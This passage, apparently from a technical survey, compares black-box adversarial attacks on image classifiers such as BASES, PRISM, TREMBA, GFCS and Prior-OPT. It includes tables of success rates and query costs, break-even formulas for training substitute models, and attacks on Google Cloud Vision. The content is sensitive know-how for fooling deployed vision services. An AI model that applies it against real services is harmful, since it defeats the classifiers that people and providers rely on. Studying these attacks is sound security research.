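The last median is 54 times the one above it, which is close to the number of queries (50) used to replace each probability reading. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for a Clarifai service. At that price, the three medians would cost roughly $28, $120 and $6,500 per image. They ran no untargeted attacks, so their results don't show how much of this cost comes from requiring a specific label.

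### Both goals under one protocol

Cai and colleagues' comparison fills that gap for attacks that use substitutes. They used 1,000 photographs with assigned targets and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and stopped each attack after 500 queries, or 50 for their own method, BASES. P-RGF estimates gradients with help from a substitute's gradient. TREMBA searches the internal space of a generator trained on substitutes. ODS queries along directions that vary a substitute's outputs. GFCS follows substitute gradients and switches to ODS when those gradients fail. The table shows success rates on VGG-19, with the average number of queries in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

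| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Queries per success, untargeted | Queries per success, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 93.5% (156) | almost 0% | 191 | – |
| ODS | 99.9% (38) | 49.0% (261) | 39 | 781 |
| GFCS | 100.0% (14) | 89.1% (101) | 14 | 162 |
| TREMBA | 99.7% (2.4) | 89.2% (92) | 3.9 | 153 |
| BASES | 99.8% (1.2) | 95.9% (3.0) | 1.3 | 5.1 |

The averages in brackets evidently leave out failed attacks. ODS failed on 51% of targeted images, using 500 queries on each. If its average of 261 included these failures, the successful attacks would have taken only about 12 queries each, and the reported spread would be about twice as large. The last two columns add the queries used in failed attacks, which come to $L(1-p)/p$ per success for a limit of $L$ queries and a success rate of $p$.

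By this count, a targeted attack needs 4 times as many queries as an untargeted one with BASES, 12 times with GFCS, 20 times with ODS and 39 times with TREMBA. The ratio depends heavily on the attack, as does the gap in transfer rates.

The query limit can also affect which attacks look useful. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 29 query-based attacks with targeted and untargeted goals, and ranked P-RGF close to the best score-based attack for both. Its near-total failure in Cai and colleagues' targeted test may therefore be due largely to the limit of 500 queries. In both studies, attacks that combine queries with substitutes did best for both goals. MCG was the best score-based attack overall in *BlackboxBench*. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes it as a generator trained across several substitutes and then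 adapted to the victim with a few queries.

### Directions from the ensemble, decisions from the victim

Without substitutes, an attacker has to search among all possible changes to the image. An ensemble narrows the search to a few changes that are likely to work, and the attacker queries the victim to find out which of them do. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* introduced PRISM in 2019, a targeted attack that applies this approach to a victim that returns only its top label and score. Like the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, PRISM starts with an image of the target class and moves it towards the original, but it takes every gradient from about ten ready-made networks. The attacker sends no queries until the image is within the perturbation budget, then uses the victim's answers to decide whether to keep a change or return to an earlier image that the victim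 had confidently given the target label.

The group compared PRISM with an ordinary ensemble attack and with Ilyas and colleagues' method, on 100 photographs with a budget of 0.05. PRISM-R, a variant, uses a random subset of the ensemble at each step. Median queries for successful attacks are in brackets, except in the last column, which gives averages:

| Victim | Ensemble, one query | Ensemble, up to 1,000 | PRISM, up to 1,000 | PRISM-R, up to 1,000 | No substitutes, up to 100,000 |
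|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 12% | 26% (2) | 69% (11) | 75% (14) | 88% (44,158) |
| ResNet-101 | 47% | 83% (1) | 88% (8) | 93% (12) | 89% (32,864) |
| VGG-16 | 47% | 82% (1) | 89% (10) | 90% (13) | 94% (28,875) |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 84% (1) | 95% (8) | 96% (11) | 91% (34,689) |

Much of the benefit on the last three victims came from continuing to alter the image and check the victim's answer, which gained the ordinary ensemble attack 26 to 36 points. This was not enough on Inception v3, which none of the substitutes closely resembled, and starting from the target class made a much larger difference there.

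The medians were about ten queries, but some images needed many more. Trying the ensemble attack, PRISM and PRISM-R in turn took an average of 28 to 107 queries per success, still several hundred times fewer than the average without substitutes. The attack without substitutes also succeeded on some images where the others failed. Adding it as a last resort raised the success rate to between 94% and 100%, but it also raised the average to between 1,419 and 13,477 queries, because a few difficult images took most of the queries.

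The group also added the substitutes one at a time, starting with the most accurate. These are PRISM's success rates and median queries at five sizes:

| Substitutes | Inception v3 | ResNet-101 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% (89) | 7% (84) | 3% (248) |
| 4 | 16% (27) | 56% (16) | 27% (34) |
| 7 | 54% (12) | 83% (8) | 54% (17) |
| 8, with VGG-11 added | 60% (10) | 85% (8) | 85% (12) |
| 10 | 69% (11) | 88% (8) | 86% (10) |

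Adding VGG-11 as an eighth network in the ensemble raised success against VGG-16 from 54% to 85%. It added only 6 points against Inception v3 and 2 against ResNet-101, so the jump against VGG-16 came from the two networks being in the same family rather than from the larger ensemble. Unrelated networks also helped when there were enough of them. Success against Inception v3 rose from 2% to 69% with no other Inception network in the ensemble.

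### Searching over the weights

BASES uses the victim model's outputs to set the ensemble's weights. The attacker first makes an image with equal weights and sends it to the victim. If that image fails, the attacker picks one substitute, makes one image with its weight raised and another with it lowered, and sends both. The weights that bring the victim's output closer to the target label become the new starting point. For example, with four substitutes at 0.25 each and a step of 0.1, raising one weight and rescaling all four to sum to 1 gives 0.32 for that substitute and 0.23 for the others, while lowering it gives 0.17 and 0.28. The search adjusts one weight per substitute, 20 in the main tests, instead of every pixel value.

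In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, adaptive weights barely improved untargeted ensemble attacks, but those attacks set the weights without querying the victim model. BASES, which adjusts the weights using the victim's responses, produced the target label on VGG-19 for 54% of images at the first query and 96% within 50 queries. On DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, its targeted success rate exceeded 99% with an average of 1.8 queries. Adjusting one weight at a time worked about as well as using the exact gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the weights, which only a white-box attacker could compute.

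It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the weights. The average successful attack on VGG-19 took three queries, enough to try equal weights and adjust the weight of one substitute. Each new image starts from the previous perturbation, so later queries also benefit from more gradient steps. Continuing the attack with fixed weights greatly helped the ordinary ensemble in the PRISM experiments, and might explain part of the gain here. A test that continued BASES with equal weights would separate the two effects.

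The ensemble also suited these victims because it included models closely related to each of them: two VGG networks, two DenseNets and a ResNeXt. In a further test, Cai and colleagues attacked VGG-19 as a practice victim, saved the 50 queries for each image, and replayed them against six other classifiers that returned only labels. Targeted success was close to 100% on five of them, but on ViT-L-16, a large transformer, it rose only from 18% to 63%.

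BASES averages the substitutes' losses, which Cai and colleagues found more effective than averaging probabilities or logits. Dong and colleagues had ranked averaging losses last, but they tested untargeted attacks, so the difference in attack goals could explain the conflicting results.

In an untargeted test on Google Cloud Vision, BASES changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries each. In a test on a single image, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, PRISM-R made the service label a photograph of two skiers as a dog-like mammal after about 500 queries. The PRISM-R group estimated that the earlier attack by Ilyas and colleagues would need 20,000.

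### Three ways to spend queries

An attacker can rely on transfer and send only the finished image, use queries up front to train substitutes, or use queries on every image. Transfer alone needs the fewest queries, but its success depends on having suitable substitutes, as the one-query column for PRISM's victims shows. The choice between the other two depends on how many images the attacker wants to create.

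Suppose training takes $T$ queries and each finished image then takes one. If the alternative costs $c$ queries per image, the totals are equal at

$$n = \frac{T}{c - 1}$$

images. Gao and colleagues spent 4,800 queries on five substitutes for MNIST. Yang and colleagues spent 4 million on two for CIFAR-100. The next table uses both as training costs. It also includes Square, a random search without substitutes, for which Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, report 99.6% untargeted success on Inception v3.

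| Alternative | Goal | Queries per image | Images to recover 4,800 | Images to recover 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | Targeted | 11,550 | 1 | 347 |
| Square | Untargeted | 221 | 22 | 18,182 |
| GFCS | Targeted | 101 | 48 | 40,000 |
| GFCS | Untargeted | 14 | 370 | 307,693 |
| BASES | Targeted | 3.0 | 2,400 | 2 million |
| BASES | Untargeted | 1.2 | 24,000 | 20 million |

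If training used 6,400 queries, as in Papernot and colleagues' work, the numbers in the fourth column would rise by about a third, except in the first row. Training makes up for the queries it uses after fewer images when the attack is targeted, because each targeted image would otherwise need more queries. When the alternative is GFCS, this takes 48 targeted images or 370 untargeted ones.

These figures are only illustrations, because the query counts for training come from easier datasets than the query counts per image. On MNIST, where the comparison is fairer, Bhagoji and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel attack used 62,720 queries on each digit, so training substitutes with 4,800 would save queries from the first image. GFCS and BASES also assume that the attacker already has good substitutes, and such an attacker has little reason to train more. Training substitutes is therefore worth considering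 mainly for an attacker who has none and would otherwise use gradient estimation or Square.

The break-even point also depends on the success rate. If trained substitutes produced the target label on half of the images, each success would take twice as many queries. The break-even point against targeted GFCS, which uses 162 queries per success, would move from 48 images to 60. The attacker would also have to accept failure on the other half of the images or use more queries on them.

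The number of queries needed per image has continued to fall for untargeted attacks. Krone and colleagues train a small model during each attack to predict which changes will succeed, and use it to choose the next query. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, their method averaged 107 queries, against 147 for Square and 233 for SimBA, an older random search. All three succeeded on more than 99% of images. On Inception v3, however, Square averaged fewer queries than their method.

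### Weighing substitutes by labels alone

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses several substitutes to attack a victim that returns only its top label. The attack searches for the direction in which the wrong label lies closest to the original image. To measure the distance along a direction, the attacker repeatedly halves an interval to find where the label changes, which takes many queries. An earlier method, Sign-OPT, saves queries by checking only whether a small change in direction makes the distance shorter or longer.

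An attack that uses one yes-or-no answer per direction gives every direction equal weight, so a good substitute's direction counts no more than a random one. Ma and colleagues' formula gives an average cosine of about 0.029 between the true gradient and an estimate from 200 random directions in an image with 150,528 pixel values. Replacing one random direction with a substitute's direction whose own cosine is 0.1 raises the average only to 0.036. With the correct weight for each direction, it would be about 0.11. Ma and colleagues' method, Prior-OPT, approaches this by using a few more queries to measure how useful each substitute's direction is. They report better query efficiency than 11 other attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

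A direction that leads to the target label on the victim may lead to a different label on the substitute, or to none the attacker can use. Ma and colleagues therefore add a step to targeted attacks, choosing a new target label for the substitute before computing its gradient. The mismatch between networks' distant labels hampers targeted transfer and also complicates targeted attacks that use queries.

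### Victims trained to resist

Queries help much less when none of the substitutes provides a useful search direction. Djilani and colleagues ran BASES and TREMBA as untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, BASES succeeded on 81.1% of images and TREMBA on 89.6%. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, they succeeded on only 2.8% and 3.6%, well below Square's 16%. In a further test on a robust victim, doubling the number of queries raised the success rate of BASES from 13.8% to 14.1% and that of TREMBA from 32.7% to 37.8%.

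Changing the substitutes made more difference to BASES, which can't make up for the wrong kind of ensemble by reweighting it. Using an ensemble of robust networks raised its success rate against a robust Swin transformer from 1.3% to 12.6%, but lowered it against the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%.
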